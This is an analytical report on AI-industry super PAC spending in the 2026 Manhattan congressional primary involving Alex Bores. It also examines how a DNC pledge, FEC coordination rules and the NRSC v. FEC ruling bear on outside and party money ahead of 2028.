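Josh Vlasto, a co-leader of Leading the Future, accused Anthropic of funding "dark-money groups" to elect Bores. The accusation is partly fair, because Jobs and Democracy PAC has to name only Public First Action, not the nonprofit's own donors. Anthropic's gift is public, but Carson described the source of the other $30 million only in general terms. The accusation does not fit Dream NYC, which named its donors in its filings. Leading the Future's largest donors were also public, so the funding behind the attacks on Bores was more transparent than some of the funding behind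 his support.

### The totals

| Super PAC | Position on Bores | Main source of money | Reported spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against | Leading the Future | More than $8.1 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For | Public First Action | $13 million to $15 million |
| You Can Push Back | For | Chris Larsen | $1.9 million by 4 June |
| Dream NYC | For | Individual donors | $581,549 by 4 June |

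Reports give similar figures for the money spent against Bores, but their figures for the money spent supporting him vary more. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts Public First's share at roughly $13 million, while Stan gives about $15 million. With the other super PACs included, City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) puts the total supporting him at around $18 million, and Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) puts it at $19 million. Leading the Future claimed on primary day that five super PACs had spent $21 million for Bores. So the often-quoted figure of about $21 million for the whole race probably covers only Think Big and Jobs and Democracy PAC, and leaves out several million dollars from Larsen and others.

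The filings Transformer had collected by 4 June showed $5.5 million spent for Bores and $4.2 million against him. About 70% of the spending for him and half of the spending against him therefore came in the last three weeks before the vote.

### What the ads and the candidates said

Think Big focused heavily on Palantir, whose immigration work had become contentious in Democratic primaries. One of its late ads questioned Bores's stated reason for leaving the company. The group also argued that he was beholden to Anthropic and other tech billionaires. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is a funder of Leading the Future, so he helped pay for attacks on a former Palantir employee for having worked there. A viewer who heard only the name "Think Big" at the end of the ad would not have guessed this.

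The choice of topic made sense because voters in the district were unlikely to turn against a candidate for wanting to regulate AI companies. In a June 2025 poll, 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act. Outside groups often attack a candidate over whatever will hurt most, which may have nothing to do with why their donors want the candidate to lose.

Bores made the attacks a central part of his campaign. In an article published a week before the vote, he wrote that a victory would show other politicians "that the spending can be withstood" (Bores, 2026). That became harder to argue once Anthropic's allies began outspending his attackers. At the debates, his opponents described him as a pawn in a corporate battle. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, told him he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores replied that the dispute was over regulation,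 not between two companies, and that teachers, tech workers and progressive activists were also on his side.

Both descriptions are partly true. Anthropic publicly supported AI safety laws before this race and still does, and people can believe in a law and also benefit commercially from it. Still, a member of Congress elected with $18 million from people who share an interest in one industry's rules would have had some reason to be grateful to them, whatever their motives.

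### How far the money decided the result

Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Schlossberg got 11%, Nina Schwalbe 7% and George Conway, a lawyer known for opposing Trump, 6%. Lasher's margin over Bores was about 5,000 votes, according to The Information. That implies a turnout of roughly 125,000, so outside groups spent about $400 for each vote Bores received.

The $8 million of attacks may well have moved 5,000 votes against Bores, but they also had other effects that probably helped him. The small margin therefore doesn't show that the attacks caused his loss.

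Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin credits the backlash for most of Bores's rise in the polls since then. He is not neutral, and an unknown candidate who campaigns hard for months can rise without attacks funded by billionaires. Still, the attacks do seem to have brought Bores national attention that a two-term state legislator would not otherwise have had.

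The attacks also brought him money. Carson's group, Public First, existed to oppose Leading the Future, and Larsen said that his decision to get involved "resulted directly" from threats to make examples of candidates. If Leading the Future had ignored the race, Public First might still have spent money on the author of the RAISE Act, but surely much less. The $8 million spent attacking him may have drawn in $10 million or more of extra support.

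Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler, the retiring member, had chosen him as a successor, and Governor Hochul endorsed him. Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, put $10 million behind him. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was expected to win. This support is enough to explain his four-point victory without crediting an AI super PAC.

Leading the Future did not claim victory. When Axios asked about the result, Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who favour a national framework. Calvin took this as a sign that its leaders knew they were not responsible for the result. The group also had little to celebrate, since Lasher supports a moratorium on building data centres and pledged to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores. Carson had said before the vote that his side would "win either way".

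Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks neither network got what it wanted. Leading the Future did not keep a supporter of regulation out of Congress, and Public First could not say it had elected a champion. But he points out that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. That signal is less clear, because a state legislator considering an AI bill could conclude that it will bring either $8 million of attacks or $18 million of help.

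### The pledge applied to the race

Suppose the DNC's terms had applied, all eight candidates had signed, and a party body had controlled debates they badly wanted to join. Suppose also that each campaign had reported every ad it could.

Bores's campaign would have reported Think Big, and each of his seven rivals would have had to denounce its spending, though most of them had nothing to do with the group. Jobs and Democracy PAC, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC supported Bores, so his rivals would have reported them, and he would have had to make a separate statement about each. If five groups supported him, as Leading the Future said, he would have had to make five statements. If the same donors had all given to Jobs and Democracy PAC instead, he would have had to make only one statement for the same $18 million.

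Lasher would have had to make a statement about Bloomberg's $10 million if it went through a super PAC, but not if Bloomberg had bought the ads in his own name.

Under the pledge, the candidates would have made ten statements in all about the AI groups, or twelve if there were five groups behind Bores. The pledge would not have barred any of the roughly $27 million the groups spent. If Bores had denounced Jobs and Democracy PAC by 4 June, when it had spent $3 million, he would not have had to make another statement about the $10 million or more that followed.

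### What the statements might have done to donors

Leading the Future's donors would have had little reason to care if candidates denounced the spending. They wanted Bores to lose, and a statement from Lasher or Schlossberg would not have made his defeat less likely. Several of the donors also give heavily to Donald Trump, so they presumably do not depend on the approval of Manhattan Democrats. And if they wanted to warn other politicians, seven denunciations would have publicized the warning further.

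Bores's supporters had more reason to listen. Larsen and Carson wanted him in Congress and might have stopped their ads if he had convinced them that the ads were hurting him. But everyone would have known that he had to make the statement in order to debate. Persuading them to stop would have gained him nothing and lost him his main response to Think Big.

If Bores's allies had taken the statement at face value and stopped spending, he would have faced $8 million of attacks with only his own campaign's money to answer them. Rahm Emanuel's worry about defenceless candidates fits that outcome quite well. In the actual race, Bores was well defended because nobody asked his allies to stop and they had more money than his attackers.

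The People's Pledge of 2012 would have put much more pressure on the groups supporting Bores. At the 50% rate, he would have owed charity about $9 million, equal to the maximum primary contributions of 2,571 donors. He could hardly have paid that, so groups that wanted him to win would have had a strong reason to stay away. Think Big, which attacked him, would have had no such reason unless his rivals had agreed on how to split the payment for its ads.

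### What they might have done to voters

Voters who followed the race already knew that AI money was involved, because newspapers covered it heavily, the candidates argued about it at debates, and Bores talked about it often. A statement on a party website would have told them very little new.

A pledge like the DNC's might have changed the argument between the candidates. Schlossberg could have asked Bores why he had formally denounced groups whose help he was still receiving. Bores could have replied that all the others had signed statements too, and that he had no control over the groups. The exchange would probably have confused people, because the same wording would have covered both attacks paid for by opponents of Bores's law and support from people who agreed with it. Voters who wanted strict AI rules had good reason to distinguish the attacks from the support, unlike voters who disliked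 all corporate money.

Lasher made the most effective statement of the race in his victory speech, when he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues "from either of you" on protecting children. The remark was news because he had chosen to make it, but he made it after the polls had closed and the attacks on his main rival had ended. A rule like the DNC's would at least have made him say something earlier.

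Such statements may also be popular, which gives candidates a reason to make them even without a pledge. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other.

### AI money in the rest of 2026

An unusually large share of the AI groups' spending went to the Bores race. By late June, according to Transformer's figures in Rogelberg's article, the groups that favour stronger safeguards had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, about two thirds of it to help Bores. The groups that favour lighter rules had spent $22 million, more than a third of it against him.

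Trackers disagree somewhat about the national totals, probably because they differ on which groups count as AI groups. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that follows political money, had counted $43.3 million in spending on congressional races by mid-July (WYSU, 2026). Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, had counted $55.5 million on federal races by mid-August, out of $107 million raised, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). By the November election, its count had reached $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, as Stan reports. That is about 2% of all outside spending on those elections. Around 30% of the $79 million was spent on the Bores race, and the other 67 seats drew about $800,000 each on average.

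The groups did poorly in competitive races in November. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races also lost, but Republicans did badly overall that night, so this is weak evidence about the ads' effect. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, where its money was unlikely to change who won but might earn some goodwill.

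Think Big also spent money supporting New York Democrats. Citation Needed, White's publication, lists $1.1 million for Representative Ritchie Torres and about $290,000 for Representative Yvette Clarke. The group could therefore support or oppose a Democrat who runs for president. Under a pledge like the DNC's, Torres would have to denounce Think Big for helping him, while Bores's rivals would have had to denounce it for attacking Bores.

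### 2028 and the ways around the pledge

Neither network appears to have announced plans for the Democratic presidential primary by early December 2026. Both have reason to be interested, because they disagree about whether federal law should override the states' AI rules, and the next president could sign or veto such a law. Leading the Future ended the midterms with just over $20 million, and its donors could easily add more. The $20 million alone is more than Persist PAC spent for Elizabeth Warren in 2020.

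The AI networks may decide not to spend on the presidential primary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Kovacevich doubts there will be another fight like the one over Bores soon. But he was talking about the two networks clashing in one race, and a single network could still spend $20 million on ads for a presidential candidate it liked.

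The pledge would cover all four super PACs in the Bores race if they advertised for or against a Democratic presidential candidate on television, online or by mail. It would also cover Public First Action if the nonprofit bought the ads itself. The richest donors could avoid it most easily, since Andreessen, Brockman or Larsen could each pay for a national campaign personally. Anthropic or any other AI company could buy ads under its own name, though few firms would want their brand on an attack ad in a primary.

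Companies could share the cost of ads and keep their names off the screen by using a trade association. Suppose ten AI companies each paid $2 million in dues to a new association, which then bought $20 million of ads for candidate A. A would not have to denounce the ads, and viewers would see only the association's name. If a company gave its $2 million to Think Big instead, it would appear in Think Big's FEC reports, and A would have to make a statement.

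Setting up an association requires time and legal fees, though, so a group that already has a super PAC would more likely keep using it. To limit the embarrassment, it could put all the money through one organisation, unlike Bores's supporters, who used more than one.

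## Coordination and party money: what candidates control themselves

Candidates cannot stop an AI company or a billionaire from buying ads, but they do decide what they tell a super PAC's staff, what they post on their own websites, whose fundraisers they attend and which contracts they sign. A pledge can restrict all of these directly because they are the candidate's own actions. The DNC's published terms leave most of a candidate's dealings with outside groups unrestricted, but they are much stricter about money that candidates raise or spend together with the party.

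### The FEC's test for coordination

Super PACs cannot legally coordinate their ads with candidates. The FEC considers an ad coordinated only if it meets all three parts of a test covering payment, content and conduct.

The payment part only requires that someone other than the campaign paid, which is true of every super PAC ad.

An ad meets the content part of the coordination test if it calls for a candidate's election or defeat, explicitly or in effect, or if it reuses the campaign's own material. In a presidential primary, an ad also meets it by naming a candidate and running in a state during the 120 days before that state votes.

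An ad meets the conduct part of the test if the campaign asked for the ad, helped decide its content, audience or timing, or discussed the campaign's plans with the spender in detail. The FEC also counts information that reaches the spender through a consultant or employee who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days.

The content part allows some cooperation early in a race. If a state votes on 1 February 2028, the 120 days start on 4 October 2027. In June 2027, candidate A's staff could probably help a super PAC plan a television ad in that state about A's record on drug prices, as long as the ad did not mention the election or reuse campaign material. The DNC pledge has no such window, so A might have to denounce an ad that A's staff had legally helped to plan.

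### Hints, fundraisers and canvassing

When the FEC adopted the conduct rules in 2002, it said that a request on a public web page does not count as a request to a particular spender, but that the same words emailed to a few chosen people would.

Campaigns therefore post their instructions to super PACs in public. This is called redboxing, after the red borders that some campaigns put around the text. Candidate A's website might say that "voters in Nevada need to see that Governor A lowered drug prices". Political consultants understand "see" as a request for television ads and "read" as a request for mail. The super PAC's staff can follow the instructions without speaking to the campaign. Regulators could choose to treat this as coordination, and Philadelphia's ethics board does so in city elections.

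Candidates can also help super PACs raise money. A candidate may be the guest of honour at a super PAC's fundraiser. The candidate may personally ask each individual for up to $5,000, while the super PAC's staff can ask the same people for much more, such as $5 million.

Since March 2024, candidates and super PACs have also been able to plan door-to-door canvassing together. Texas Majority PAC, a Democratic group, had asked the FEC whether it could consult candidates about its paid canvassers' scripts and leaflets. The FEC said it could, because the test for coordinated ads covers only public communications, such as broadcasts and mass mailings, and canvassing is not one. Later that year, Elon Musk's America PAC did much of Donald Trump's canvassing in the swing states.

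Since the DNC pledge exempts canvassing, candidate A could plan a $5 million operation with a super PAC and never have to denounce it.

The DNC could have asked candidates to give up redboxing, super PAC fundraisers and joint canvassing. Candidates control all three, so no donor could make them break the promise. The promise would not have stopped independent ads, but super PACs would have had less guidance and help from candidates.

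### Asking a group to stop

A candidate's plain public request that a super PAC stop advertising is almost certainly legal, although campaigns sometimes say they can't make one because the law forbids coordination. The conduct rules concern requests to create or distribute an ad, not requests to stop. If the group agrees, there is no ad to treat as a contribution. If it refuses, its ads run against the candidate's wishes.

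A private conversation is riskier. If candidate A phones a super PAC and says, "Stop attacking B and talk about my record in Nevada," A has asked for a particular message in a particular place. If the group then runs that ad, it has probably coordinated with A. Even a public request can work as a redbox if it describes the ads A would prefer.

The DNC could therefore have required candidates to publicly ask groups to stop, using standard wording that gave no hints about other ads. Donors would still have known that candidates had to make the request.

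### Who enforces the coordination rules

The FEC cannot currently enforce any of these rules. It needs at least four members to approve enforcement actions, but Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reports that it lost its quorum 19 months ago and has only two of its six seats filled, both by Democrats. More than 300 enforcement cases have piled up, and about a third are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

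The Senate was expected to vote on the evening of 7 December 2026 to confirm two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the FEC. That would give the commission four members, two Democrats and two Republicans. Enforcement takes four votes, so all four would have to agree before the FEC could act on a complaint. The FEC often deadlocked along party lines even with all six members.

Campaigns that ignore the rules still take some risk. Garrett (2025), writing for the Congressional Research Service, explains that the law stays in force without a quorum and that the FEC can enforce it once the quorum returns. The Justice Department can bring criminal cases in the meantime. A campaign that coordinates illegally in 2027 could in theory face a civil penalty as late as 2032, which would be too late to help the rivals the campaign had beaten.

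The DNC can act much faster because it can keep a candidate out of the next debate without anyone's vote in Washington. It can also use the campaign finance reports that Greenwood notes the FEC has continued to publish. Rival campaigns can search these reports for breaches of the pledge.

### NRSC v. FEC

Political parties have more freedom to coordinate with candidates than super PACs. Federal law has long let a party plan spending with its candidates, up to a limit. In 2024 a national party could spend up to $32.4 million in coordination with its presidential nominee. On 30 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down those limits 6–3 in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*.

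The case began in 2022, when Senate candidate JD Vance, Representative Steve Chabot and two Republican campaign committees sued the FEC. They argued that a party has a First Amendment right to plan its campaign spending with its own candidates. An appeals court ruled against them because the Supreme Court had upheld the limits in 2001. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the federal government agreed with the challengers. The DNC and two other Democratic committees joined the case to defend the limits.

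Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion applied the anti-corruption test. The one serious argument for the limits under that test was that a donor who has given a candidate the legal maximum could give far more to the party, which could then spend the money on that candidate.

Kavanaugh answered that other rules already deal with this. If a donor earmarks a gift to the party for a particular candidate, the law counts it as a gift to that candidate. Parties and candidates must also disclose what they receive and spend. Most states let parties coordinate largely as they like with candidates for state office, yet no evidence had emerged that donors were using this to buy favours.

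He also argued that the limits had weakened parties compared with outside groups. In the 2024 election cycle, PACs raised more than $15.7 billion and parties raised $2.7 billion. That comparison exaggerates the strength of super PACs because the larger figure covers all PACs. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the dissent, replied that if the Court was worried about super PACs, it could reconsider the rulings that had created them.

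The decision does not let super PACs plan their ads with candidates. Kavanaugh wrote in a footnote that it does not address the limits on coordinated spending by outside groups. Kagan hinted that those limits may soon be at risk.

### A cheque for $551,300

Kagan's dissent explains how a large donor could use the ruling. In her example, a presidential candidate called John Smith signs a joint fundraising agreement with the national party and all 50 state parties. Under this kind of contract, a candidate and party committees raise money together and divide each cheque by a formula. Smith and the parties call their joint committee the John Smith Victory Fund.

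The donor with $5 million could write the fund a single cheque for $551,300. The fund would stay within each committee's legal limit by giving $7,000 to Smith's campaign, $44,300 to the national party and $10,000 to each state party.

Most of the money would then move to the national party, because party committees may transfer unlimited sums to one another. In October 2020, for example, the Nebraska Democratic Party received $4.3 million from the Biden Victory Fund and sent the same amount to the DNC a day later.

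Before June 2026, the national party could spend little of this money directly on Smith's campaign. It could give him $5,000 per election and coordinate spending with him up to the cap. It can now pay all his general election bills, including advertising, rent and catering. In the evidence before the Court, one campaign had made its own ad and sent the invoice to the party, which replied, "Received. Will process."

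Kavanaugh said that any agreement to steer the donor's money to Smith would break the earmarking rule. But Kagan seems right that nobody needs such an agreement, because the fund has Smith's name on it and the party wants him to win. So for donors, a gift to the party has become more like a gift to the nominee. Skadden likewise expects that the ruling may make national parties more appealing to donors.

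### Why the ruling matters less in a primary

The limits the Court struck down applied to party spending on general election campaigns, as the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains. Hornedo reads federal law as still restricting parties before the nomination. If a state party coordinates its spending with one candidate in a primary, the spending generally counts as a contribution, which is capped at $5,000 per election. The party could spend independently instead, but would struggle to prove its independence if it had raised the money jointly with the candidate.

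A joint fundraising agreement can still help a candidate in a primary, because the partners share the cost of raising money. Suppose candidate A signs one with a single state party, and each donor gives $13,500, with $3,500 going to A's primary campaign and $10,000 to the party. The partners divide costs in proportion to what each receives, so the party pays about 74%. If they spend $1 million on ads that show A and ask for donations, the party pays about $740,000. A's real share would probably be higher, since many people give small amounts that would go mostly to A.

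Ads run by joint fundraising committees can look much like ordinary campaign ads. Republicans ran some in the 2024 Senate races. When Democrats asked the FEC whether they could do the same, the commissioners could not agree.

### The pledge's terms on party money

The DNC failed to save the federal limits, but it can impose its own on candidates who want to debate. Under the pledge, candidates may not enter a joint fundraising agreement with any Democratic Party committee until they become the presumptive nominee, meaning they have effectively won but the convention has not yet nominated them. Until then, they also may not ask state, county or other local parties to run ads promoting them or opposing their Democratic rivals, or approve such ads. The ad ban covers the same media as the terms on outside ads. Candidates can still attend and promote party events.

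The DNC gives two reasons for these terms. Party committees help choose the delegates, so they should stay neutral among the candidates. The DNC also does not want primary campaigns to use up party money that the nominee will need in the general election.

Neutrality is a sensitive subject for the DNC. In August 2015, while Hillary Clinton was running against Bernie Sanders, the DNC made an agreement with her campaign, connected with their joint fundraising, that gave the campaign a say in choosing the DNC's communications director. When the terms became public in 2017, many of Sanders's supporters took them as proof that the party had favoured her.

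Breaking these terms is expensive. Suppose candidate A signs a forbidden agreement with a state party, and 500 donors give $13,500 each. To get back into the debates, A must end the agreement, and A and the party must refund all $6.75 million they received under it. If a super PAC spent the same amount on television ads for A, A would only have to complete a statement.

The DNC can demand a refund from a candidate because nobody else can sign a contract in that candidate's name. An opponent therefore cannot use this rule to drain the candidate's funds, as they could under a pledge that made candidates pay for outside ads.

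The DNC makes a similar distinction for ads by local parties. If a county party spends $50,000 on leaflets for A at the campaign's request, A has to refund the $50,000 and prove the refund was made. If the county party acted on its own, A only has to denounce the spending.

The ban on joint fundraising will be easier to enforce than the ban on requesting ads. Joint fundraising committees register with the FEC and file reports, so a rival would soon notice one. But a campaign can phone a county chair to ask for leaflets without leaving a public record. If both deny the request, the DNC may have to treat the leaflets as unrequested and settle for a denunciation.

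The table shows how differently federal law and the DNC's published terms treat several things that a candidate controls before the nomination is settled.

| What candidate A does | Federal law | DNC's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Posts hints for a super PAC online | Allowed | No restriction |
| Speaks at a super PAC's fundraiser | Allowed, but A may ask each individual for only $5,000 | No restriction |
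| Plans canvassing with a super PAC | Allowed | No restriction or denunciation |
| Signs a joint fundraising agreement with the party | Allowed | Forbidden, with full refunds |
| Asks a local party for TV ads | Generally a contribution, with a low limit | Forbidden, with a refund |

The pledge is strictest about the money with the tightest legal limits. Every gift to a joint fundraising committee is capped and comes from a named donor, while a super PAC can take $5 million from a nonprofit that keeps its donors secret. A few donors who want to help a candidate but cannot give through a joint committee may turn to a super PAC. The DNC still has a good reason to be stricter about joint fundraising, because a super PAC, unlike a party committee, does not help run the primary.

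The restriction is also temporary. Once a candidate becomes the presumptive nominee, the party can join that candidate in a victory fund and accept cheques for $551,300.

### The governors' objection

Democratic governors complain that these terms favour members of Congress. The dispute became public on 5 December 2026, when Politico published an interview with Andy Beshear, the governor of Kentucky, from the Democratic Governors Association's winter meeting. According to Hornedo's account of the article, the association said that the rules undercut governors in favour of Washington insiders and candidates with federal accounts. Katie Hobbs, the governor of Arizona, who had just succeeded Beshear as the association's chair, said that governors start at a disadvantage.

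Federal law lets candidates move money between their own federal campaigns. A senator with $20 million left in a Senate account can put all of it into a presidential campaign on the first day, but a governor cannot use any of the money in a state campaign account.

Many governors also have federal PACs, which can help them build a base of donors but cannot pay for their presidential campaigns, including ads. Beshear's PAC was spending $2 million on other Democrats' races in 2026, with a focus on governors and states that vote early in the presidential primary (Sonka, 2026, *Beshear PAC spending big to swing governor races, early presidential primary states*). This spending may win Beshear some friends in those states.

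Hornedo repeats the balances that Politico reported for four possible candidates:

| Member of Congress | Federal campaign account | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Kelly | More than $26 million | End of September 2026 |
| Senator Cory Booker | About $23 million | Mid-November 2026 |
| Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | More than $16 million | Mid-November 2026 |
| Representative Ro Khanna | More than $16 million | Mid-November 2026 |

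To match Kelly's $26 million, a governor starting from zero would need about 7,400 people to give the $3,500 maximum for the primary. Most members of Congress have far less than these four, so only a few have this advantage. Candidates also used it in the 2020 race, when Sanders transferred about $12.7 million into his presidential campaign, Elizabeth Warren $10.4 million and Kirsten Gillibrand $9.6 million. Gillibrand dropped out before voting began despite the transfer.

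Beshear proposes that the DNC let each candidate sign a joint fundraising agreement with one state party. A donor who had already given the candidate the maximum could then give up to $10,000 more a year through the same appeal. Politico described such agreements as uncommon, but said *NRSC v. FEC* had made them usable as a way around the contribution limits.

Hornedo replies that the pledge did not create the governors' disadvantage. Members of Congress could transfer federal money before the DNC wrote the pledge, and could still do so if the DNC withdrew it. The pledge's terms do not affect the money a candidate already has when entering the race.

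He is right about the cause, but the governors have a point. Joint fundraising is one way for a candidate without a federal account to catch up. The pledge takes that option away just as the Supreme Court has made it more valuable. The loss is modest because a state party can do little for one candidate before the nomination is settled.

Beshear's proposal would also do little to close the gap. If every candidate may sign with one state party, Kelly can sign with Arizona's and still keep the $26 million. Governors might gain a little more than senators, since a governor is often the leading figure in the state party and already knows its donors. But the state parties would no longer be neutral, and preserving their neutrality is one of the DNC's two reasons for the ban.

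The DNC could address the gap directly by limiting how much money candidates in its debates can transfer from earlier federal campaigns. A limit of $5 million, for example, would remove most of the head start that Kelly and Booker have. Candidates control these transfers completely, so a pledge could restrict them as easily as it restricts joint fundraising. Members of Congress would object that their donors gave the money legally and under their own names. Hornedo's account mentions no governor asking for such a limit.

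A DNC official has called the terms final, and the party shows little sign of reopening them. The official acknowledged that campaigns had raised concerns. Beshear says he has discussed the pledge with Ken Martin and that the party recognises the problem. He has not said he would refuse to sign.
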